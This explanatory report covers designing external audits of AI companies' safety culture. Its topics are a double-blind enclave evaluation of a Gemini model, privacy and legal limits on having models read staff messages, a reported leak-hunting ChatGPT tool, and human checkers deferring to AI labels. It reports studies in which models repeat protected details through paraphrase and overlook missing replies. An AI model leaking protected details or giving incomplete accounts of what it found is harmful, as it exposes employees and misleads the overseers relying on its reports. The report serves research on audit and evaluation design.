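In August 2026, Google, AVERI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, described the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's commercial AI model on another's questions while keeping the model secret from the evaluators and the questions secret from the model's owner. Evaluators who test a model through its normal online service hand their questions to the company, which might train on them, even by accident. The company could instead give the evaluators the model's weights, but it would risk losing control of them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only public material. Neither side therefore had a real secret at stake.

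The new pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. AVERI's questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The enclave was a single machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 chip. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

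Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, but the only special power this gives that party is to switch the enclave off. Both parties request the signed fingerprint of the software. Each then uploads its code and secret material, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. They decide beforehand who will receive the result. If a party wants to hide part of its code, a program checks that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in their own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the evaluator could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions.

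The often-repeated figure of a slowdown under 5% comes from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023. Trask and colleagues cite it but report no measurement of their own. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Gemini relies on Google's proprietary code, and rewriting it to use only approved public functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that was not on the approved list and that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source, because each build uses private signing keys.

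The pilot's most serious weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, but here the provider was also the company under test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to trust Google more as a result. An auditor of staff messages should rent the enclave from a provider with no stake in the auditee and have someone else verify the attestation. Such a provider may be hard to find, since Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

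MINT Research reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test and gave Google a confidential report. Outsiders learned that the method can work for a real product, but nothing about how safe that product is, because nobody published a safety score for the model.

### What would have to change to read staff messages

In the pilot, the company needed to protect its model, and the evaluator needed to protect its questions. In an audit of messages, the company needs to protect its archive, and the model is only the auditor's tool. The auditor can therefore choose an open-weight model and public code, which lets both sides inspect all the software except the prompts and avoids the uninspectable code that AVERI had to accept.

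The computing is manageable for a small model. One of Duddu and He's models, with 8 billion weights, needed about a quarter of a second per question when it handled eight at a time. At that speed, a single machine could label 2 million short threads in about six days. A larger, more accurate model might need several linked machines. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as the next step.

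An enclave can also leak information through the order in which a model opens records. Someone watching the storage system may learn which threads matter without reading them. The order reveals nothing if the model labels every thread once in a fixed order, but an agent that follows leads would reveal a lot. Duddu and He's method can hide an agent's choices by scanning the whole database for every question, though they call this prohibitive above 100,000 records.

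A harder problem is that people still have to check the flagged threads and read the reference sample, which in the earlier example was 20,000 threads, or 1% of the archive. A practical audit would probably combine two of the arrangements: the model would read everything inside an enclave, and a few vetted people on the premises would read the random sample and the flagged threads. Outsiders would then read only about 2% of the threads, which would be a large gain in privacy.

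An enclave also cannot verify that the records are complete. It can fingerprint the files the company uploads so that nobody can swap them later, but if the company leaves out a private channel, the enclave will still produce a valid attestation. Finally, the two parties in the pilot each approved the code that would handle their own secrets. In an audit of messages, the company and the auditor would approve the code, but most of the private information would belong to employees, who would have no role in the procedure unless someone added one.

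### How summaries can identify people

Removing names from a summary can hide people's identities from strangers without hiding them from coworkers. For example, a summary might read, "In March, a tester objected to a weakness in a foreign-language filter, and a director decided to release the model anyway." Everyone who worked on the launch can tell who the tester and the director are. The tester's own managers can identify her most easily, and they also decide her pay.

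Even when codes replace names, the text contains clues to who wrote it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer personal details such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy. Quoting the text directly is riskier still, because the company can search its archive for the exact words and find the author in seconds.

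Paraphrasing hides protected information from a search for exact words but doesn't remove it. In Duddu and He's test, one model repeated a protected detail word for word in 22% of its answers to indirect questions. When another model also counted paraphrases and descriptions, the share was 49%. An auditor who checks a draft report only by searching for names would miss more than half of such leaks.

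Minimum group sizes offer some protection. The auditor might publish no figure for a group of fewer than ten people, much as Clio deletes small clusters. This prevents a reader from looking up a team of two, but not from working out one person's figures by subtraction. If a report gives 14 unanswered concerns for a department of 40 people and 11 for the same department without its head, then the head raised the other three. Large groups also give no protection when everyone in them has the same result. If a report shows that managers answered none of a team's concerns, readers learn that everyone who raised one got no answer.

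Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what published figures reveal about one person. The auditor adds random noise to each figure so that the result would be almost as likely if that person's messages were missing. Formally, for any two archives D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

probability that the result from D is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the result from D′ is in S

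In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 1, including one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that data.

The noise usually added to a count has a scale equal to the most one person could change the count, divided by ε. Suppose the auditor counts at most ten concerns per person and sets ε to 1. The scale is then 10, and 95% of the time the noise will be less than 30 in either direction. That hardly matters for the company's 4,000 concerns, but the published figure for a team with 20 concerns could be anywhere from zero to 50, which is too wide a range to be useful. Each further figure about the same people weakens the protection, so ten figures at ε = 1 give a combined ε of up to 10.

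Protecting managers takes much more noise than protecting testers, because one manager may reply to hundreds of concerns. If a director could have answered 300, hiding her influence on the count of answered concerns takes noise of up to about 900 in either direction. The auditor has to decide whether executives should have the same protection as their staff. There is a good case that they shouldn't, since the audit is partly meant to examine how they use their authority.

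Quotations and accounts of a single launch are often the most persuasive findings, but differential privacy can't protect the people in them because it applies only to statistics. For these findings, the auditor's best option is to ask the person who raised the concern before publishing anything that colleagues would recognise. Asking is also risky, because it may reveal that the person's messages drew attention.

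### European law on reading staff messages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company or its auditor processes data about identifiable people in the EU, even if only a model reads the messages. The company needs one of the legal grounds the regulation lists, and the obvious ones don't fit well. European regulators consider employees' consent unreliable because people may be afraid to refuse their employer. A legal duty to be audited counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so the Illinois statute wouldn't qualify.

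The remaining legal ground is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of its staff. This ground isn't enough by itself for especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or union membership, and millions of messages will certainly contain some. The auditor should try to filter out such messages before the main reading, though the filter must process them to do so. The company will normally also have to assess the risks in writing and tell employees what it is doing and why. Employees can ask for a copy of the data held about them, which may include the model's labels.

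The leading European court case on employers reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. In 2007 a Romanian firm recorded just over a week of an engineer's messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using a work account for personal purposes. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect the engineer's private life.

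Under the judgment, national courts should ask whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began, how much the employer read and for how long, and how many people saw the results. They should also ask whether the employer had a good reason, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the employee as a result. An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of messages than to record who wrote to whom. An audit that reads every message does badly on the amount read, but it could do well on the other points, especially if few people see any text and nobody loses a job because of the audit.

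Staff are most candid in messages they wrote before they knew an auditor would read them, but the company gave no specific notice that those messages would be audited. A general policy saying that the company may monitor work accounts might not meet the notice requirement. The safest course in Europe is to announce the audit and read only what staff write afterwards, though they will be somewhat less candid.

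Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data, such as faces and voices. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, analysing the sentiment of written text falls outside the ban. An auditor could therefore have a model label a meeting transcript as tense, but having it infer tension from the speakers' tone of voice in a recording would probably break the law.

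The Act also classes any AI system meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as "high-risk". Employers who use such a system will have to tell workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. An audit tool that profiles individuals would almost certainly count as high-risk, but one that reports only rates for large groups might not. No court seems to have ruled on a case like this.

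These rules matter even to American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff there and in Dublin. The UK has kept much of the GDPR and is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Bărbulescu ruling was based on. A single thread may include engineers in Dublin and San Francisco, so it may be simplest for the auditor to apply the stricter rules to everyone.

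### American federal law

US federal law gives employees much less protection. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting messages or breaking into stored ones, but interception is generally legal if one party consents, and whoever provides a messaging system may read what is stored on it. When an outside firm such as Slack holds the messages, employers usually rely on the permissions in their contract and on a policy telling staff to expect no privacy. No general federal law requires private employers to disclose their monitoring, though a few states do, including New York. California, where many AI companies are based, has applied its consumer privacy law to employees' data since 2023.

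One important limit comes from the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions. An employer that spies on them for doing so may break the law. The Act does not protect supervisors, and it is less clear that it covers colleagues who discuss the danger a model poses to the public, which is the kind of conversation safety culture auditors most need to find.

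### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

Staff have reason to worry about an audit tool even where it is legal. In February 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to identify employees who leak information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the report, which cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to this system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system then suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

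The evidence for the reported system is weak because it comes from one anonymous source, and a company has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak its secrets. But the system would need much the same abilities as an audit tool. Software that can connect a tester's complaint to a later launch decision can also trace a newspaper paragraph to the tester. It could also trace a paragraph in an audit report, even if the auditor had paraphrased every message.

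An employee can't easily tell the two uses apart. In both, a language model has access to her messages, and her employer says there is a good reason. If she once told a journalist or a regulator about a danger, she has a strong motive not to write anything that might draw attention to her. She may also be one of the people whose concerns are most important to include in the audit.

### Whether monitoring silences staff

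Nobody appears to have measured whether employees raise fewer safety concerns once they know that a model reads their messages, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of monitoring.

Ravid and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers in a meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring. Monitoring had practically no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a weak one with stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less invasive. These results suggest that monitoring is less damaging than its critics fear, but most of the studies concern how fast or how well people work, and monitored workers can stay productive while keeping their doubts to themselves.

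Research on speech gives more cause for concern. In an online experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government monitors the internet. Those who thought others disagreed with them became less willing to give their opinion about politics on Facebook, mainly if they accepted the surveillance as necessary. An engineer who objects to a popular launch is in a similar position. However, she faces her employer rather than a government, and work messages are very different from Facebook posts about politics.

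Being watched can also lead people to hide what they do. Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese phone factory where workers had found faster methods but hid them when managers were near. Putting a curtain around some production lines raised their output by 10% to 15%. Employees at an AI company might similarly move an argument from Slack to Signal if they knew an AI model would audit their Slack messages.

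An auditor could measure whether the audit discourages employees from putting concerns in writing by introducing it in stages. Suppose the company has 40 similar teams and the auditor chooses 20 at random to start six months before the rest. If those 20 teams write 30% fewer concerns than the others over the six months but file as many bug reports, the audit is probably discouraging written concerns. The company would have to tell both groups truthfully which messages the auditor will read and when. An anonymous survey could then show whether people had stopped raising concerns or were raising them elsewhere.

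### How much the safeguards help

The most basic safeguard is a contract that forbids the company to use the audit's results for discipline, performance reviews or leak searches. This promise is more credible if the company never receives the labels on individual threads, and if the auditor logs every query and deletes the labels on a fixed date. But the company still owns the messages and can run its own model over them, whatever the contract says about the audit. The auditor should therefore ask the company to disclose every other use of AI on staff messages, and can check the agent logs for undisclosed uses.

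Banning the tool from scoring individuals would prevent some abuses, such as a manager asking for a list of the most negative employees, and would make the tool less likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The ban can't be absolute, because some findings are about one person, for example, that one director overruled six serious objections. People should investigate these cases, with a record kept of who asked to see the name behind a code and why.

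Legal protection for people who raise concerns is growing but narrow. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law covers reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It may not cover a worried remark to a colleague in a chat, which is the kind of message an audit could reveal.

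The auditor could look for retaliation by checking a year later what happened to the people whose concerns it flagged. This would catch only large effects. If 12% of 200 such people had left the company, compared with 8% of similar colleagues, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The company should also agree in advance to let the auditor investigate any dismissal of someone whose message appears in the report.

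Asking each employee for consent would ruin the audit, even though it seems like the fairest approach. If 90% of staff agreed and a typical thread involved five people, only about 59% of threads would have everyone's consent. The missing threads would not be a random sample, since people in a dispute with their managers may be the most likely to refuse.

Collective consent avoids this problem. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides can't agree. Most American AI companies have no union or works council, but they could let staff elect a small panel to approve the codebook's broad definitions, the excluded channels and the rules on output, and to halt the audit if the company breaks them. Panel members would answer to their colleagues, so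 their approval would probably reassure staff more than a promise from the chief executive. An auditor should be wary of any company that refuses to let such a panel see how the tool works.

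## From flagged messages to audit findings

A flag means only that the reading model has put a thread in a category. Before the auditor can publish a finding, people have to work out what happened, and an alarming thread may have a harmless explanation.

### One objection, from flag to finding

Suppose a project manager writes in a launch channel on Monday 1 June that two weeks of misuse testing won't fit before the release on the 12th, so the team will do four days. An engineer answers, "Four days won't cover the multi-step attacks, and that's where the last version failed." Nobody replies, and the company releases the model on the 12th. The reading model labels the thread "concern raised" and "test cut or moved for a deadline", and adds "no written answer found".

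All three labels are correct, and the manager may have ignored a specific warning to meet a date. Before concluding that, the auditor looks for a reply in direct messages, email and tickets. It finds none, but the calendar shows that the engineer, the manager and the head of testing met on the morning of 2 June. There are no notes from the meeting.

Next the auditor finds in the test system's logs that a different team ran the multi-step attacks on 9 and 10 June. These tests matter only if the team ran them on the version the company released, so the auditor compares the version numbers and reads the results.

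Then it interviews the engineer in private and asks what happened after she wrote the message, without telling her what is in the logs. She says the head of testing offered to have another team cover those attacks, and that this satisfied her. The manager gives the same account in a separate interview. Two matching accounts and a log from the time are good evidence that the company dealt with her concern. There may still be a smaller finding, for example if the release approval records that the team completed all its planned tests.

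The same flag could have led to a different finding. If the logs had shown that the attacks ran on 16 June, the finding would have been that the company released the model before testing it, whatever anyone promised at the meeting. If no tests had run, and the manager remembered a conversation that the engineer didn't, the auditor could have reported the objection, the missing test and the conflict between the two accounts. A company under audit has an obvious reason to offer an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs to check it as carefully as an accusation.

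Interviews can also expose staff whose messages the auditor has flagged. If it interviews only them, their managers will soon guess why. It should interview plenty of other staff too, so that an invitation reveals little.

Spoken answers can change the company's response rate considerably. In the earlier example, managers gave written answers to half of the 3,600 real concerns the model found, leaving 1,800 without one. If the auditor investigates a random 100 of those and learns that managers dealt with 30 in some other way, the response rate is about 65%, with a range of roughly 60% to 70%. The auditor should publish this figure alongside the 50% for written answers. At four hours a case, 100 investigations would take 400 hours, and investigating all 1,800 would take four people a year.

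### Checking 23,560 flags

Somebody has to remove the false alarms before any of this can start. Reviewing the hypothetical company's 23,560 flags at two minutes each would take about 785 hours, or a month's work for five people, and cost about $39,000 at $50 an hour. Two minutes is less than half the time allowed in the earlier cost estimates, and should be enough to reject a routine question but not to understand a dispute. Having two people check every flag separately would double the hours.

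If that is too much, the auditor can check all the flags where a mistake would matter most and a random sample of the others. Suppose 3,000 flags come from channels about launches and safety tests. Checkers read all of these and 2,000 of the other 20,560, which takes 167 hours. If 204 of the 2,000 contain real concerns, then about 2,100 of the 20,560 do, give or take 260, which is precise enough for estimating a rate. But the auditor can't investigate the other 1,900 or so, because it doesn't know which of the unread flags they are.

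Checkers also need to read some threads that the model didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for American food benefits, in which cases without a flag still go through ordinary review. This made the results depend less on how well the AI detected errors. Reviewers who failed to correct a flagged error were a bigger problem, because flagged cases got no further review. An auditor should therefore have a second person reread a sample of the flags that the first person rejected.

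### When checkers defer to the model

People who see a model's answer first tend to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a codebook with 20 labels. When five people labelled each excerpt without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident.

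Labels produced this way are useless for testing the model. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The people who label an auditor's reference sample should therefore never see the model's labels. Trained checkers may do better, since Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and deliberately ambiguous material. But judging whether a manager's reply is substantive is ambiguous too.

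Checkers also miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on which emissions to count. By analogy, someone checking a model's audit findings might well spot a misquoted message but accept "great catch, thanks" as a substantive answer because the model had labeled it as one.

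Participants rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to supply a correction for each one they rejected. An auditor should therefore make accepting a flag as much work as rejecting it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures, so it may help to include some sceptics among the checkers.

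Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experienced readers did better in a study of nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False alarms strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers rated scans "unremarkable".

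Training in AI may not be enough either. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than those given unaltered advice.

Checkers can also relax when the model raises no flag. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had volunteers at a British university look for simulated cancers that appeared in 10% of mammograms. The volunteers relied too much on the detection software's messages, but they missed fewer cancers when it displayed only warnings than when it also labelled the images it judged clear. Audit software should therefore not print "no concern" beside unflagged threads. Better still, it could hide every label until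 the checker has recorded a judgement.

Missing replies are a particular problem because models are bad at noticing what isn't there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports this weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, failed to fix it. In a study it cites, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, though they did no better with outright errors. An auditor could ask the model to quote the message that answers each concern, and apply the label "no written answer found" only when it can't. The model would then be looking for something present, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on workplace messages.

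### Why people should sometimes look first

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that checking an AI's work can narrow what people think to look for, even if everything the AI wrote is correct. His subject is safety engineering, where an AI might draft a list of ways a robot could hurt someone. An engineer who starts from this list tends to let it define what counts as a hazard. She spends most of her time verifying the items on it and doubts any hazard the AI left out. Managers who have seen the AI finish in minutes also give her less time.

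Siddique supposes that the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI alone 65%. He then multiplies her ability to find what the AI missed by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the share of effort left for her own search, 0.7 for discoveries that survive her self-doubt, and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. The product is about 0.1, so together they find:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.68

This is 68% of hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. If she makes her own list first and the AI then looks for gaps, his formula gives 90%.

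He chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. The comparison also favours his conclusion, because it shortens the schedule only when the AI goes first. Without that cut in time, going AI-first would still reach only 70%. The largest drop comes from the 0.3, which assumes that someone who puts 30% of her effort into searching finds 30% as much. That is probably too low, since people often find the obvious problems early.

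Still, an auditor can test the idea with little effort. Before anyone opens the flags, two investigators could read the approvals, tickets and channels for a few launches and write down what worries them. Comparing their list with the flags would show what each missed.

### How much evidence is enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, and say that no generally accepted and detailed enough criteria exist yet for frontier AI. For a finding about an event, a reasonable minimum would be two kinds of evidence, such as a message and a test log, with at least one dating from the time of the event. The people involved should have had a chance to explain, and an auditor who did not work on the case should have tried to disprove the finding. The panel that reviewed Boeing similarly combined documents with interviews and surveys.

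Sometimes the company will refuse to provide the missing piece. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company gives no adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. This wouldn't apply to the 2 June meeting, because nobody took notes for the company to hand over.

The wording of a conclusion should depend on how much of this evidence the auditor has. The table gives three conclusions, from weakest to strongest. The first two concern versions of the invented case in which no innocent explanation emerged.

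| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "On 1 June an engineer objected in writing to a shortened misuse test. We found no written reply in the records we received." | The thread, a search of the other records, and an estimate of how many records could be missing |
| "The company released the model without the tests that the engineer had asked for, and nobody able to delay the release dealt with her objection first." | Also test logs for the released version, separate interviews with everyone at the meeting, and the company's reply |
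| "Last year, managers dealt with 80% of serious written concerns in ordinary weeks and 35% in the two weeks before a release." | Also a random sample of threads covering the whole year, labels by people, margins of error, checks for spoken answers, and a comparison chosen in advance |

The most cautious conclusion could easily be the most misleading. It would be literally true even if the head of testing had solved the problem at the meeting, but most readers would assume that the company ignored the engineer. An auditor who knows about a spoken answer has to include it. Only the conclusion about the whole year describes a habit, but it doesn't explain why the habit exists. If the company released only two models that year, the 35% covers just two fortnights.

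Brundage and colleagues' example of an auditor's conclusion at their second assurance level includes having "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". In the invented case, that could be true even if nobody had answered the engineer, because the right person may have signed the approval without reading her message.

### The company's reply and the published report

The company should see the draft before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues propose fixed points at which it can correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document the responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor responded. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator could settle the dispute while the rest of the audit continues.

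This works best if the draft separates factual claims from judgements. The company can use a log to disprove a claim such as "The multi-step attacks did not run before 12 June", but it shouldn't be able to remove a judgement such as "The manager's response was inadequate", only argue against it. If colleagues would recognise the manager from the draft, he should also get a chance to reply separately from the company, which may be happy to let him take the blame.

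Brundage and colleagues suggest a lightly redacted version of the report for other employees and relevant government bodies, in addition to the full report for the board and executives and the summary for the public. The public summary would follow a standard form and cover the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company writes it, the auditor would attest that it is fair. Arbitration would also settle disputes about redactions, which would be a useful check on an auditor who otherwise makes the final decision.

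An audit of culture needs two changes to this plan. The full report should keep the codes in place of names, because the company's executives will read it. If a finding concerns the chief executive, the auditor should take it first to board members who don't work for the company. The version for employees is especially valuable because some of them witnessed the events and can say if the account is wrong.

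### Why a single score would mislead

Investors, insurers and legislators might prefer one number for each company's safety culture. Two invented companies with the same average illustrate the problem with this.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concerns that managers answered | 90% | 60% |
| Planned safety tests finished before release | 50% | 90% |
| Staff who say they would raise a concern | 70% | 60% |
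| Simple average | 70 | 70 |
| Average with double weight on concerns | 75 | 67.5 |
| Average with double weight on tests | 65 | 75 |

Company A releases models with half its tests unfinished, and Company B leaves many serious concerns unanswered. These are the most useful facts, and the average hides them. Either company can rank higher depending on the weights, and there is no evidence about which weights best predict accidents at an AI company.

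Companies could also raise their scores without improving their safety practices. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that people judged by a measure start to optimise the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Suppose Company A planned ten tests this year and finished five. If it plans only six next year and again finishes five, its completion rate will rise from 50% to 83% and its average from 70 to 81, even though it finished the same number of tests.

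Companies can manipulate separate figures too, but if the share of planned tests that a company finished jumps, readers can ask how many it planned. The auditor could therefore publish a short, fixed set of rates, with the margin of error and underlying counts for each. Anyone who needs a pass mark could set a minimum for each rate, so that a good staff survey couldn't make up for skipped tests.

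### What another auditor needs to repeat the work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work so that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. If a model read the records, the documentation has to include the model's exact version and settings. Companies withdraw old models from their online services, which is another reason to use an open-weight model. The auditor should also publish how often the labels changed when the model read the same threads twice.

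The second auditor also needs the prompts, every dated version of the codebook, and the rule for joining messages into threads. It needs the sampling plan, including each thread's chance of selection and the random seed. It should also get the labels the human checkers assigned before they settled their disagreements.

Disputed findings can be checked only if the records still exist. The company should preserve the archive it supplied, and the auditor should keep digital fingerprints of the files. Keeping records conflicts with the promise to protect staff by deleting the labels on individual threads. One compromise is to seal the labels with a third party until the dispute period ends, perhaps after two years, and then delete them.

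Rerunning the model would cost about $21,600 at the earlier prices but would show only that the auditor had described its method honestly. The test is harder if the second auditor uses its own model and checkers. Some difference between the results is normal. If each auditor estimates the response rate from 200 randomly chosen concerns, one could find 50% and the other 58% by chance.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Nobody seems to have done this for safety culture, but a trial would be fairly cheap. Two teams could receive the same 50 case files, with the messages, logs and interview notes, and decide separately whether the company dealt with the concern in each file. If they disagreed on 15 of the 50, the auditor would need to improve its codebook or rules of evidence before publishing findings about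 a real company.
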